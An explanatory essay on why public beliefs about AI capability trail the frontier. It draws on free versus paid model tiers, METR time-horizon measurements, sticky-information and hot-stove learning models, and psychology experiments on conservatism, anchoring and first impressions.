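# Why public beliefs about AI capability lag behind the frontier

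## What it means to say that the public is behind

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) systems could not reliably pass a medical licensing exam, write working software from a simple request or answer doctoral-level science questions. Three years later the leading systems could do all of these, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. People disagree about whether public beliefs about AI have changed as fast. Many who build AI or use it heavily think they have not. They believe most people judge the technology by old, free or weak versions, and so underrate what the strongest ones can do.

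In an April 2026 post on X, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, described a growing gap in people's understanding of AI. Willison (2026) quotes part of the post. Karpathy gave two explanations for the gap. The first was that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and had let that experience settle their view of AI in general. The second, which applied even to people who paid for the best models, was that the largest recent gains were in programming, mathematics and research, which most people never ask an AI to do. Improvements in search, writing and everyday advice were much harder to notice.

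Karpathy traced this unevenness to training methods and money. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs, works best where a computer can check the result. Code can be run against tests, but an essay is much harder to score. Technical work is also worth more to business customers, so AI companies concentrate their staff on it. He contrasted OpenAI's free voice assistant, which fumbled simple questions in videos shared on Instagram, with Codex, the company's programming agent, which could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base.

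Two months earlier, the start-up founder Shumer (2026) had made the point about free versions more bluntly in *Something big is happening in AI*, comparing judging AI by free ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone.

Karpathy's two explanations lead to different expectations. If people think little of AI because they tried a weak model, a week with a strong one should change their minds. If the gains are in work they never do, a week with the strong model will improve their emails slightly but won't change their opinion much. Shumer addressed both cases by telling his readers to select the most capable model in the settings and give it a contract or a messy spreadsheet instead of a quick question.

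### Models, tiers and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the big AI companies work with new models weeks before release and see early training data on future ones months ahead. Even an attentive outsider with the most expensive subscription therefore trails the frontier by some weeks.

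A free tier is the version of a service that people can use without paying, usually with a weaker model or tight limits on the strong ones. OpenAI promises free users unlimited everyday text messages in its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, so for plain conversation the difference is the model. In October 2026, free users got GPT-6 Luna, most paying users got GPT-6 Sol, and the most expensive reasoning option ran on GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The Decoder had complained in August, one model generation earlier, that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning, and that many didn't realise it because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT" (*OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*). OpenAI objected that the new free model was better than the old one. The Decoder accepted this but kept its criticism, which was reasonable,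 since a free tier can improve every few months while its distance from the frontier stays the same or grows.

A product that feels advanced does not always contain an advanced model. In April 2026, Willison noticed that ChatGPT's voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which placed it in the GPT-4o generation, about two years behind. He thought people would naturally expect the AI they can talk to would be the smartest one, but it was not. His observation describes voice mode as it was in April, and by October OpenAI was rolling out a newer voice model, GPT-Live-1.1.

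A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more computing power. The Safety Report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model compared how well a pencil, coffee beans and a candle fitted the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Someone who had seen only the first answer could reasonably have a low opinion of AI.

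An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer of its own. Shumer described using one in his work in early 2026. He would explain in plain English what an app should do and leave for four hours. The agent wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through its buttons, and fixed whatever did not work.

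By December 2026 the strongest systems could work on technical problems for long periods with little supervision. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a gold-medal score. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced always-on agents called dots, each with its own cloud computer, which keep working towards a goal between conversations. In mid-October it updated its GPT-6 Pro model so that several agents could work on different parts of a task in parallel. The Safety Report, published in February 2026 on evidence from before December 2025, had said that AI could not do independent multi-day projects or mathematics that needs novel insight. Both statements were out of date by the end of the year. Few people could see this for themselves, because OpenAI first offered dots to adult subscribers on its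 Pro and Business Premium plans, and left out Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

### Uneven capability

Systems that do some hard tasks well also fail at some that look easy, a pattern researchers call "jagged" or uneven capability. A small change of wording can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. This makes it very hard to judge AI, because a few trials are weak evidence of how a system will do on the next task.

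In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) gives another reason why users may find a system worse than its average score. He compares the system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the system handles correctly, and the planks between them sag more over longer spans. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In the full model, where the pylons stand at random points, the span a user lands on is on average twice as long as the average span.

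Improving the system does not remove the effect. Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of the way on the longer ones. Gans assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, which may not be true of real tasks, and he does not measure any actual product. But his arithmetic shows that a user's poor impression and a good average test score can both accurately describe the same system.

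### Capability, pace, risk and approval

People who call the public "behind" often conflate four things: beliefs about present capability (what AI can do today), beliefs about pace (what it will be able to do by a stated future date), beliefs about risk (the harm it might cause), and approval or dislike of AI as a whole. Researchers can test a belief about present capability immediately and a belief about pace once the date arrives. Beliefs about risk are harder to test because they depend on rare or future events and on how people would respond to them. No test can show that a dislike of AI is correct or incorrect.

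VandeHei and Allen describe a mid-career manager who uses AI as a search engine and to tidy emails, finds it useful on some days and unimpressive on others, worries that it may threaten their job, and does not understand the hype. Suppose this manager says in December 2026 that no AI can work unattended on a long project, that AI will nevertheless take over much office work within five years, and that it could be catastrophic. The statement about present capability is wrong. The prediction about pace may turn out right, but nobody can check it yet. The head of alignment science at Anthropic, a leading AI company, also takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, and according to VandeHei and Allen put the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. A programmer who uses agents all day could be right about what they can do now and far too confident about what they will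 do next year.

Shumer's essay shows how easily an argument can move from beliefs about present capability to beliefs about the future. His account of his own working day is testimony about what AI can do now. His assurance that whatever "kind of works" today will work almost perfectly in six months is a forecast, which that account does not prove. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, similarly separated Shumer's claims. They agreed that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and his other conclusions irresponsible.

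Approval of AI is the least reliable measure of what people know about it. In the survey behind *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), only a third of AI practitioners took a favourable view of the technology's long-term impact, compared with a tenth of the public. Most practitioners know the field and still did not take a favourable view, so the lack of one is not evidence of ignorance.

### Lag as a length of time

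People are behind when their picture of AI used to be accurate but no longer is. If a person answers a question on date *t* and that answer was last correct on date *s*, the lag is *t* − *s*. Shumer had the same idea in mind when he told readers who found ChatGPT unimpressive in 2023 or early 2024 that they "were right" and thought their mistake was to keep that opinion.

To take an example from the Safety Report's list, someone who says in December 2026 that AI cannot carry out a multi-day project on its own is giving the answer that most experts gave based on the evidence available a year earlier. That answer stopped being correct at some point during that year, so the person is at most about twelve months behind.

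The same lag produces a larger error when AI improves faster. The Safety Report cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, someone whose beliefs are 14 months out of date underestimates this complexity by a factor of four. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, the same 14-month lag would produce an error of a factor of sixteen. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the related point that workers may steadily revise their beliefs from experience and still fail to keep pace with the technology.

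Some mistaken beliefs about AI are not out of date, because they were never accurate. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) attributes the belief that all AI systems have the same abilities, costs and problems to the umbrella term "AI", when a translation program and a conversational system differ in all of these. One person may also be two years behind on what AI can do in programming but up to date on letter-writing. A single figure for the public's lag would average over people and tasks, and it would mean little unless the researcher said which tasks it covered.

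To measure lag, a study needs a belief and a fact, each with a known date, and a fair test of the fact. Many surveys record only the belief. In the May 2025 survey for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), for example, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

The answer "sometimes" was true in May 2025 and still true in August 2026, when OpenAI reported a large fall in errors. According to OpenAI's figures, as reported by The Decoder, the share of responses with at least one factual error on finance, medicine and law prompts was about 62% lower for the new free model and 68% lower for the paid one than for the previous free default. A respondent could keep answering "sometimes" whether or not they knew about this change.

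Judging whether the public is behind requires a measure that neither understates nor overstates what AI can do. Capability means what a system can do when someone uses it well, so a trial with a weak model or a careless request proves little about the frontier. Exam scores, on the other hand, can overstate capability. A high score on the bar exam doesn't prove that a lawyer is wrong to doubt that AI can handle her cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better in tests before release than in real conditions, partly because developers have trained some models on the test questions.

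### Behind, right or too impressed

People may judge AI's capability correctly, underestimate it or overestimate it depending on the task, and one person may do all three. For example, a manager who uses AI to write emails may judge its emails correctly, underestimate its programming ability and trust its medical advice too much.

If the public is behind, as Karpathy and Shumer hold, people's answers about what AI can do should match earlier systems, and people who gain access to current ones should raise their estimates and become more accurate. Simply comparing heavy users with everyone else cannot settle this, because enthusiasts choose to become heavy users. Shumer runs a company that sells AI tools, which gives him a reason to think well of them.

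The public may instead be right about the AI it uses. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, pointed out that ChatGPT has not changed the lives of people who use it a couple of times a week at most and cannot think of anything to do with it on an average day. OpenAI describes a "capability gap" between what models can do and what people do with them. To Evans, this looked like a way to avoid admitting that the product does not yet meet a clear need. Gans's bridge gives his view some support. A walker who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres is right to stay off a bridge where the experienced average is 6.8, even if the engineer reports an average of 5. If this hypothesis is correct, a stronger model would barely change people's estimates of how well AI handles the tasks they already do. They could still be wrong when they generalise from those tasks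 to AI as a whole.

The public may instead overrate AI. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants overestimated AI agents' abilities relative to their own, and treated separate agents as a single intelligence even after seeing evidence to the contrary. As an exception, it reports that people go on to underestimate a system when their first experiences expose its weaknesses. One person could therefore overestimate a system that another underestimates, depending on whether it happened to succeed when each first used it.

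## How delay arises even when nobody reasons badly

People can hold outdated beliefs about AI without being careless or prejudiced. Finding out what the newest systems can do takes time that most people spend on other things. Some people tried an AI system once, found it poor and saw no reason to go back. Economists and organisation theorists modelled both situations long before ChatGPT, and in their models beliefs lag behind the facts even though people reason sensibly from what they see. People may also revise their beliefs too little in response to new evidence, but neither model depends on this bias.

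### Sticky information

Mankiw and Reis (2002), in *Sticky Information Versus Sticky Prices*, proposed a model to explain why inflation reacts slowly to monetary policy. Each quarter, a fraction of firms collects current information and works out new prices, while the rest keep setting prices from old plans. Every firm has the same chance of updating, however long ago it last did so. When Mankiw and Reis set the fraction at a quarter, so that a firm updates once a year on average, a sudden fall in demand had its greatest effect on inflation seven quarters later. It is reasonable for the firms to rely on old plans for a while, because collecting information and working out what to do with it is costly.

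The economist Christopher Sims developed a related theory, rational inattention. In this theory, people can process only so much information, so they pay close attention to what matters for their decisions and little attention to the rest. A roofer who has no use for AI at work loses very little if his idea of it is two years out of date.

The same arithmetic applies to beliefs about AI. Suppose that each month one person in twelve takes a proper look at the current systems and everyone else keeps the picture they had. The share of people whose picture is *j* months old is then (1/12) × (11/12)^*j*, because they updated *j* months ago and have not updated again. The average age is (11/12) ÷ (1/12) = 11 months. Half of the people have a picture no more than seven months old, but 35% have one at least a year old, including 12% whose picture is at least two years old.

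If some measure of capability doubles every *D* months, a picture that is *j* months old shows 2^(−*j*/*D*) of the current level. Multiplying this by the share of people with a picture of each age and adding up gives the average picture as a fraction of the frontier:

(1/12) ÷ (1 − (11/12) × 2^(−1/*D*))

With a doubling time of seven months, 2^(−1/7) is about 0.906 and the divisor is about 0.170. The result is 0.49, so on average people picture about half of what the frontier can do.

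This calculation assumes that people try frontier models when they update their beliefs. If they instead try models that are six months behind, each person's estimate of AI capability is multiplied by a further 2^(−6/7), or 0.55, and the average falls to 0.27. Usage records can show how often people use weaker models. The table gives both results for a doubling time of four months.

| Capability doubles every | Average picture, if people update on the frontier | Average picture, if people update on models six months behind |
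|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.49 of the frontier | 0.27 of the frontier |
| 4 months | 0.36 of the frontier | 0.13 of the frontier |

In both rows, people have the same habits, and their beliefs about AI are equally old on average. As AI progress speeds up, the public could therefore seem increasingly out of touch even if it follows AI as closely as before.

Sensible people might check on AI more often once it speeds up, which would limit how much the gap widens but not prevent it. Suppose each check takes effort *c*, and being out of date does harm *k* per month for every doubling a person has missed, measured in the same units. If capability doubles every *D* months, someone who checks every *T* months spends *c*/*T* a month on checking and loses an average of *kT*/(2*D*) a month by being out of date. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*cD*/*k*). If the best interval is 12 months when capability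 doubles every seven months, it falls to about 9 months when capability doubles every four. But by the end of those 9 months the person has missed 2.3 doublings, compared with 1.7 before.

The worked example also assumes that people expect AI to stand still between looks, which Mankiw and Reis did not assume. In their model expectations are rational, so firms with old information still forecast as well as that information allows, and only surprises make them wrong. When the central bank announced a slowdown in money growth two years ahead and everyone believed it, the cumulative cost was about a fifth that of a surprise slowdown. Similarly, someone who last looked at AI 11 months ago and knew that it doubled every seven months could triple their old estimate and be about right.

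Sticky information therefore produces a lag only if people also fail to foresee the growth. Even careful people can easily miss it when the pace changes. If capability had begun to double every four months while everyone still extrapolated at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the average belief would settle at 0.56 of the frontier, which is much better than 0.36 but still far short.

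If infrequent updating is the whole cause of the lag, people who have just used the strongest systems should describe them accurately, whatever they thought before. Most wrong answers should be ones that used to be right. And if progress stopped for a year, the gap should shrink quickly, because about 65% of people would have updated by the end of it. Contrary findings would count against this explanation. For example, if people still described the AI of two years ago a week after using the current one, the problem would be how they revise their beliefs rather than how often they check what AI can do.

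### METR's time horizons

The doubling times in these examples resemble those measured by METR, a research non-profit. METR's central measure is the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%.

To estimate it, METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success *p* falls as the human time *t* rises:

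log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*, and this *t* is the 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was around 2 hours and 17 minutes.

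Estimates of the doubling time have become shorter. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated it as 196.5 days over the whole record, but 130.8 days for the period since 2023. The estimate for the recent period fell partly because METR changed its set of tasks; the older set had given 165.3 days.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. With that doubling time, the sticky-information formula gives an average belief of 0.34 of the frontier, or 0.11 if people update on models six months behind.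 If the frontier is a 40-hour task, the average person thinks AI can do a task of about 14 hours in the first case and about 4 hours in the second.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's daily work. METR compares its agents with people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day, and gives both clear instructions and a clear criterion of success. When METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, the agents did substantially worse.

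The level of the horizon is also much less certain than its growth. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For example, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November tasks are longer, but Faisal notes that the times humans take to complete them are mostly estimates.

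*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that the analysis did not test.

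Equal doublings of the time horizon can also represent unequal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth. But if someone believes the horizon is half its true length, their error about difficulty may be larger or smaller than that fraction suggests.

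Most people don't write software, which is the most serious limitation for a study of public beliefs. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, the easily checked fields that Karpathy also singled out, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much. METR's update is consistent with this. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. The best recent models reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier all had been clearly below it.

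In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about research work inside the two companies. At 80% reliability, the time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolations from METR's measure were 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison shows how badly METR's measurements can mislead someone who wants to know how AI will do on ordinary work, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because it sets messy everyday requests against tidy test tasks.

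The sticky-information figures therefore apply to programming and similar tasks. If AI's ability at some other kind of work doubled only every 14 months, people with the same habits would on average estimate that ability at 0.65 of the frontier level.

### The hot-stove effect

In the sticky-information model, everyone is equally likely to take another look. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) studied what happens when people repeat what worked and avoid what did not. Denrell and March argued that people who learn this way stop collecting information about whatever disappointed them. They offered this as an explanation for resistance to change, which researchers usually attribute to traits such as a dislike of risk. They called this loss of information the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards won't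 sit on a cold one either.

Suppose an AI tool gets half of its tasks right and every new user tries it twice. A quarter of the users (0.5 × 0.5) see it fail both times and give up. A user who began by thinking every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely should now estimate the rate as (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), a formula called Laplace's rule of succession. This gives 0.25 after two failures, 0.5 after one success and one failure, and 0.75 after two successes. The average estimate over all users is 0.5, which matches the tool's true success rate.

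The developer then improves the tool until it gets 90% of tasks right. The three quarters of users who stayed find this out, but those who left still believe it gets 25% right. The average belief is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.74. Only the people who left are wrong, so a survey of current users would find no lag. Without the improvement, the average would still have fallen from 0.5 to 0.44, because the remaining users would have learned the true rate while the others kept their low estimate.

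Users who were lucky enough to see two successes at the start overrated the original tool at 0.75, so they kept using it. If it then succeeded in 10 of their next 20 tasks, their estimate would fall to 13/24, or 0.54. Continued use therefore exposes overestimates, but people who underrate the tool stop using it and never see the evidence that would correct them.

Denrell proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the negative bias remains even when people use a disappointing option less rather than give it up completely. Someone with two early failures would need about 22 tries of the improved tool to raise their estimate from 0.25 to 0.8, if they gave old and new results equal weight. That takes about three weeks with daily use, but almost two years with one try a month. Denrell also showed that most learners end up underestimating the option even when they revise their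 beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

Real AI systems probably produce more unlucky starts than the example does, because their failures cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a user tries one such task, and tries it again if it fails. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, the tool still succeeds half the time overall, but the share of users who see two failures rises from 25% to about 42%. If those users leave with the same estimate of 0.25, the average belief after the improvement is 0.63 instead of 0.74. A user who understood the pattern would learn less from the second failure, but few people can know about it.

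The asymmetry does not hold when use fails to reveal mistakes. If a tool is right half the time and a user notices only half of its errors, the user will believe that 75% of its answers are correct, however long they use it. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract they never read is in this position. Overrating can also survive without any use, for example when a person believes that AI can already do surgery and never has occasion to check.

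People who underrate AI can still correct their beliefs if they learn about it in other ways. An employer may require staff to use the new version, a colleague may demonstrate it, or a search engine may start to show AI answers to people who had given up on chatbots. If a twelfth of the people still away came back each month and learned the true rate, 35% of those who left would still be away after a year. By then, the average belief in the original example would have risen from 0.74 to 0.84.

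Infrequent updating (sticky information) and the hot-stove effect both produce low estimates of AI, so a survey that finds low estimates cannot show which is the cause. Under sticky information, a person whose first session went badly is as likely to try again as anyone else, whereas under the hot-stove effect that person stays away longer and keeps a lower estimate. An experimenter could randomly give newcomers easy or hard tasks, leave them alone for six months, and then record who had returned and what they believed. Everyone would then spend a week with the current system. Equal rates of return in the two groups would count against the hot-stove effect. If the group given hard tasks still gave lower estimates after a week of good results, neither model could explain it.

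## Laboratory experiments on first impressions, anchoring and slow revision

Both models in the previous section assume that people learn the right amount from what they see. Psychologists have tested this since the 1960s, and they usually find that people change their beliefs in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Participants guess which urn some poker chips came from or estimate the height of a mountain. These tasks are very different from forming an opinion about a technology, but they have right answers, so the experimenter can tell how far a belief should have moved.

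### Conservatism

In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards described two urns filled with poker chips. One holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. How likely is it that they came from the mostly red urn? *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (Benjamin, 2019), which reviews half a century of such research, reports that most people's intuitive answer is roughly 70% or 80%.

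Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. If A is the mostly red urn, B the mostly blue one and S the sample of chips, then

p(A|S) / p(B|S) = [p(S|A) / p(S|B)] × [p(A) / p(B)]

The last term is the odds before anyone draws a chip, which are 1 because the choice of urn was random. The middle term measures the evidence. A red chip is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to come from the mostly red urn, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, and the remaining four red chips give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6 to 1. The probability is therefore 29.6/30.6, or 97%.

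After a single red chip, the right answer would have been 70%. Someone who says 70% after all twelve chips has in effect used a quarter of the evidence. Edwards called this conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, he described people's changes of opinion as orderly and usually proportional to what Bayes' rule prescribes, but too small.

*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reported three experiments on what makes the error larger or smaller. Changing the initial probabilities made no difference. People came closer to Bayes' rule when each chip was weaker evidence, and they learned more when they were paid for accuracy. In one experiment, participants found out the correct answer after each of four sequences of 20 draws. By the fourth sequence their estimates had improved, but they were still too cautious.

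Benjamin combined 147 problems of this kind from 14 papers. He measured beliefs by the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which every extra red chip counts equally. On average, people moved their beliefs about 20% as far as they should have, or 38% in experiments that paid for accuracy. After only one draw, they moved 70% of the correct distance. Conservatism is therefore mostly a failure to appreciate how quickly evidence adds up. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed this in 1972 with two decks of cards. Two thirds of the cards in one deck carried a given mark, and one third in the other. They told separate groups that the mark had appeared on 4 cards out of 6, 8 out of 12 or 40 out of 60, and asked how likely it was that the cards came from the deck with more marks. The correct answers were 80%, 94% and 99.9999%, but the median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. People had responded to the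 proportion of marked cards and almost ignored the number drawn.

Conservatism preserves whatever opinion a person started with, so it can lead to underrating or overrating. With a technology that keeps improving, old opinions are more often too low, and the usual result should be underrating. But the laboratory figures suggest a fairly short delay for anyone who keeps receiving evidence. In experiments where people saw one signal at a time, Benjamin's average over several papers was that they gave each new signal 53% of its proper weight and their existing belief 88%:

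new log odds = 0.53 × (strength of the signal) + 0.88 × (old log odds)

Suppose someone puts the chance that AI can reliably do a certain job at about 5% (log odds of −3). They then watch it succeed several times, and each success is as informative as one red chip. A perfect reasoner would pass 50% at the fourth success. With the laboratory weights, the person passes 50% at the fifth. If they had discounted the new evidence but given their old belief its full weight, they would have needed seven successes. Needing one extra success barely delays a daily user, but it could delay someone who tries AI twice a year by six months.

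People varied widely around these averages. In several of the studies Benjamin reviewed, a third to a half of participants did not change their answer at all after a signal. He also found fairly good evidence that people learn less from signals that contradict what they already believe, so a convinced sceptic would probably need more than five successes.

People may also resist evidence they dislike. Someone who fears for their job may treat progress in AI as bad news, while an investor may treat it as good news. In psychological experiments, participants estimated their risk of events such as having their car stolen, then learned how common the event was. They usually revised their estimates more when the news was good. Economists' experiments with urns and quizzes have produced contradictory results, and Benjamin could not explain the disagreement. It is therefore unclear whether this bias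 would make worried people underrate AI.

Some conservatism is sensible outside the laboratory. *The importance of being conservative* shows mathematically that people usually become too confident when they treat related pieces of evidence as independent or trust unreliable data. If the twelve chips were three draws, two red and one blue, each reported four times, 70% would be exactly right. Evidence about AI often has this structure. Ten articles about an impressive result may all rely on the same company announcement, and METR found that an agent's successes and failures cluster on particular tasks. We can conclude from the urn experiments that the public reacts too little to news about AI only if we assume that people face independent, reliable evidence and know what each piece means.

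### Weak and strong evidence

Most urn experiments used fairly strong signals. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, also tested much weaker ones. They told 500 people about two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and showed them a card from one of the decks. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, to make the exact probability hard to calculate. Some pairs of decks were almost identical, while others were so different that a single card made it nearly certain which deck it came from.

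Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. On average, people treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. Where *S* is the true strength of a signal on the log-odds scale, the perceived strength was approximately

0.88 × *S*^0.76

Participants overreacted to cards that should have raised a belief from 50% to less than 64%, and underreacted to cards that should have raised it further. A card that should have raised it to 51% raised it to almost 52%, while one that should have raised it to 90% raised it to about 83%.

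Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but can only guess how strong it is. Because they know their guess is rough, they adjust it towards a typical strength, and so overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. Similarly, 500 basketball fans estimating a team's chances of winning reacted too much to a basket in the first quarter and too little to one in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index followed a similar pattern, so the artificial task and small payments cannot fully explain it. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) confirmed much of the card result in a separate experiment. Its model predicts overreaction where the environment is complex and the signals are noisy.

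This finding predicts that people will underrate AI after some news and overrate it after other news. A video of a chatbot miscounting letters is weak evidence about the frontier, since the model may be old and people share the video because it is funny. A computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture is strong evidence about mathematical ability. People who treat the two as closer in strength than they are will lower their opinion too much after the video and raise it too little after the proof. After a polished advertisement, which is also weak evidence, they will raise their opinion too much.

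Applying the card result to such news assumes that people notice the news and know whether it should raise their estimate of AI capability. Augenblick and colleagues say that their theory does not cover evidence people fail to notice, and they expect people to generally underreact when unsure which conclusion the evidence supports. Most people cannot judge a proof about four-dimensional spaces, and they may not know whether it shows great ability or is a kind of calculation that computers have always done well.

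Piccione and Rubinstein also point out, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, that people do not recognise how strongly two weak signals of a rare event support it when taken together. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and each of two independent reports is ten times as likely if the event happened as if it did not. One report raises the chance to about 9%, and both together raise it to just over 50%. Someone who thinks each report makes the event 9% likely, and then averages the two, stays at 9%. This error leads people to underrate AI when the rare event is a success few people expected, but it could equally lead them to miss an unexpected weakness.

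### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of a starting value, even an irrelevant one, to pull later estimates toward it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune for participants, then asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

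Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. People can also produce the anchor themselves. In one experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for the same numbers in descending order. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

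Large replications support anchoring in general, but with important limits. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. For anchoring, the organisers used four questions from a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, including the height of Mount Everest, with anchors that were clearly too high or too low. The effect replicated, although the estimates were closer together than in 1995. In the original study, typical answers for Everest were about 8,000 feet after the low anchor and 42,550 after the high one. In the replication, they were about 11,800 and 34,500.

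*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations between the groups it compared. That is a large effect, and it stayed large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or measured something different from the quantity people were estimating. Numbers that people merely happen to see seem to have very little effect. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reports a replication in which the effect was only 0.04 standard deviations.

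*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 participants, found that anchors had less effect when they were less informative and when people felt they knew more about the subject. These limits make anchoring more relevant to outdated beliefs about AI. An old impression of a chatbot is an informative anchor because it concerns the same kind of thing as the new estimate and was once roughly correct. Someone who last used AI in 2023 and feels they know little about it also has little confidence to revise that impression.

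If anchoring applies, people whose starting point is an old system should underrate AI, and people whose starting point is a science-fiction film or a company's boast should overrate it. In the experiments, participants usually saw the anchor number seconds before they gave an estimate. Applying the results to AI assumes that an impression several years old, which may never have been a number, affects later judgements in the same way.

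### First impressions

An early experience may also change how people interpret later ones. In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), the psychologist Solomon Asch read two groups six adjectives describing a person. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" and the other heard them in reverse. Those who heard the favourable words first formed a better impression, and 32% of them thought the person was happy, compared with 5% of the other group. Asch thought the first words changed what the later ones meant, so that stubbornness in an intelligent person might seem like firmness.

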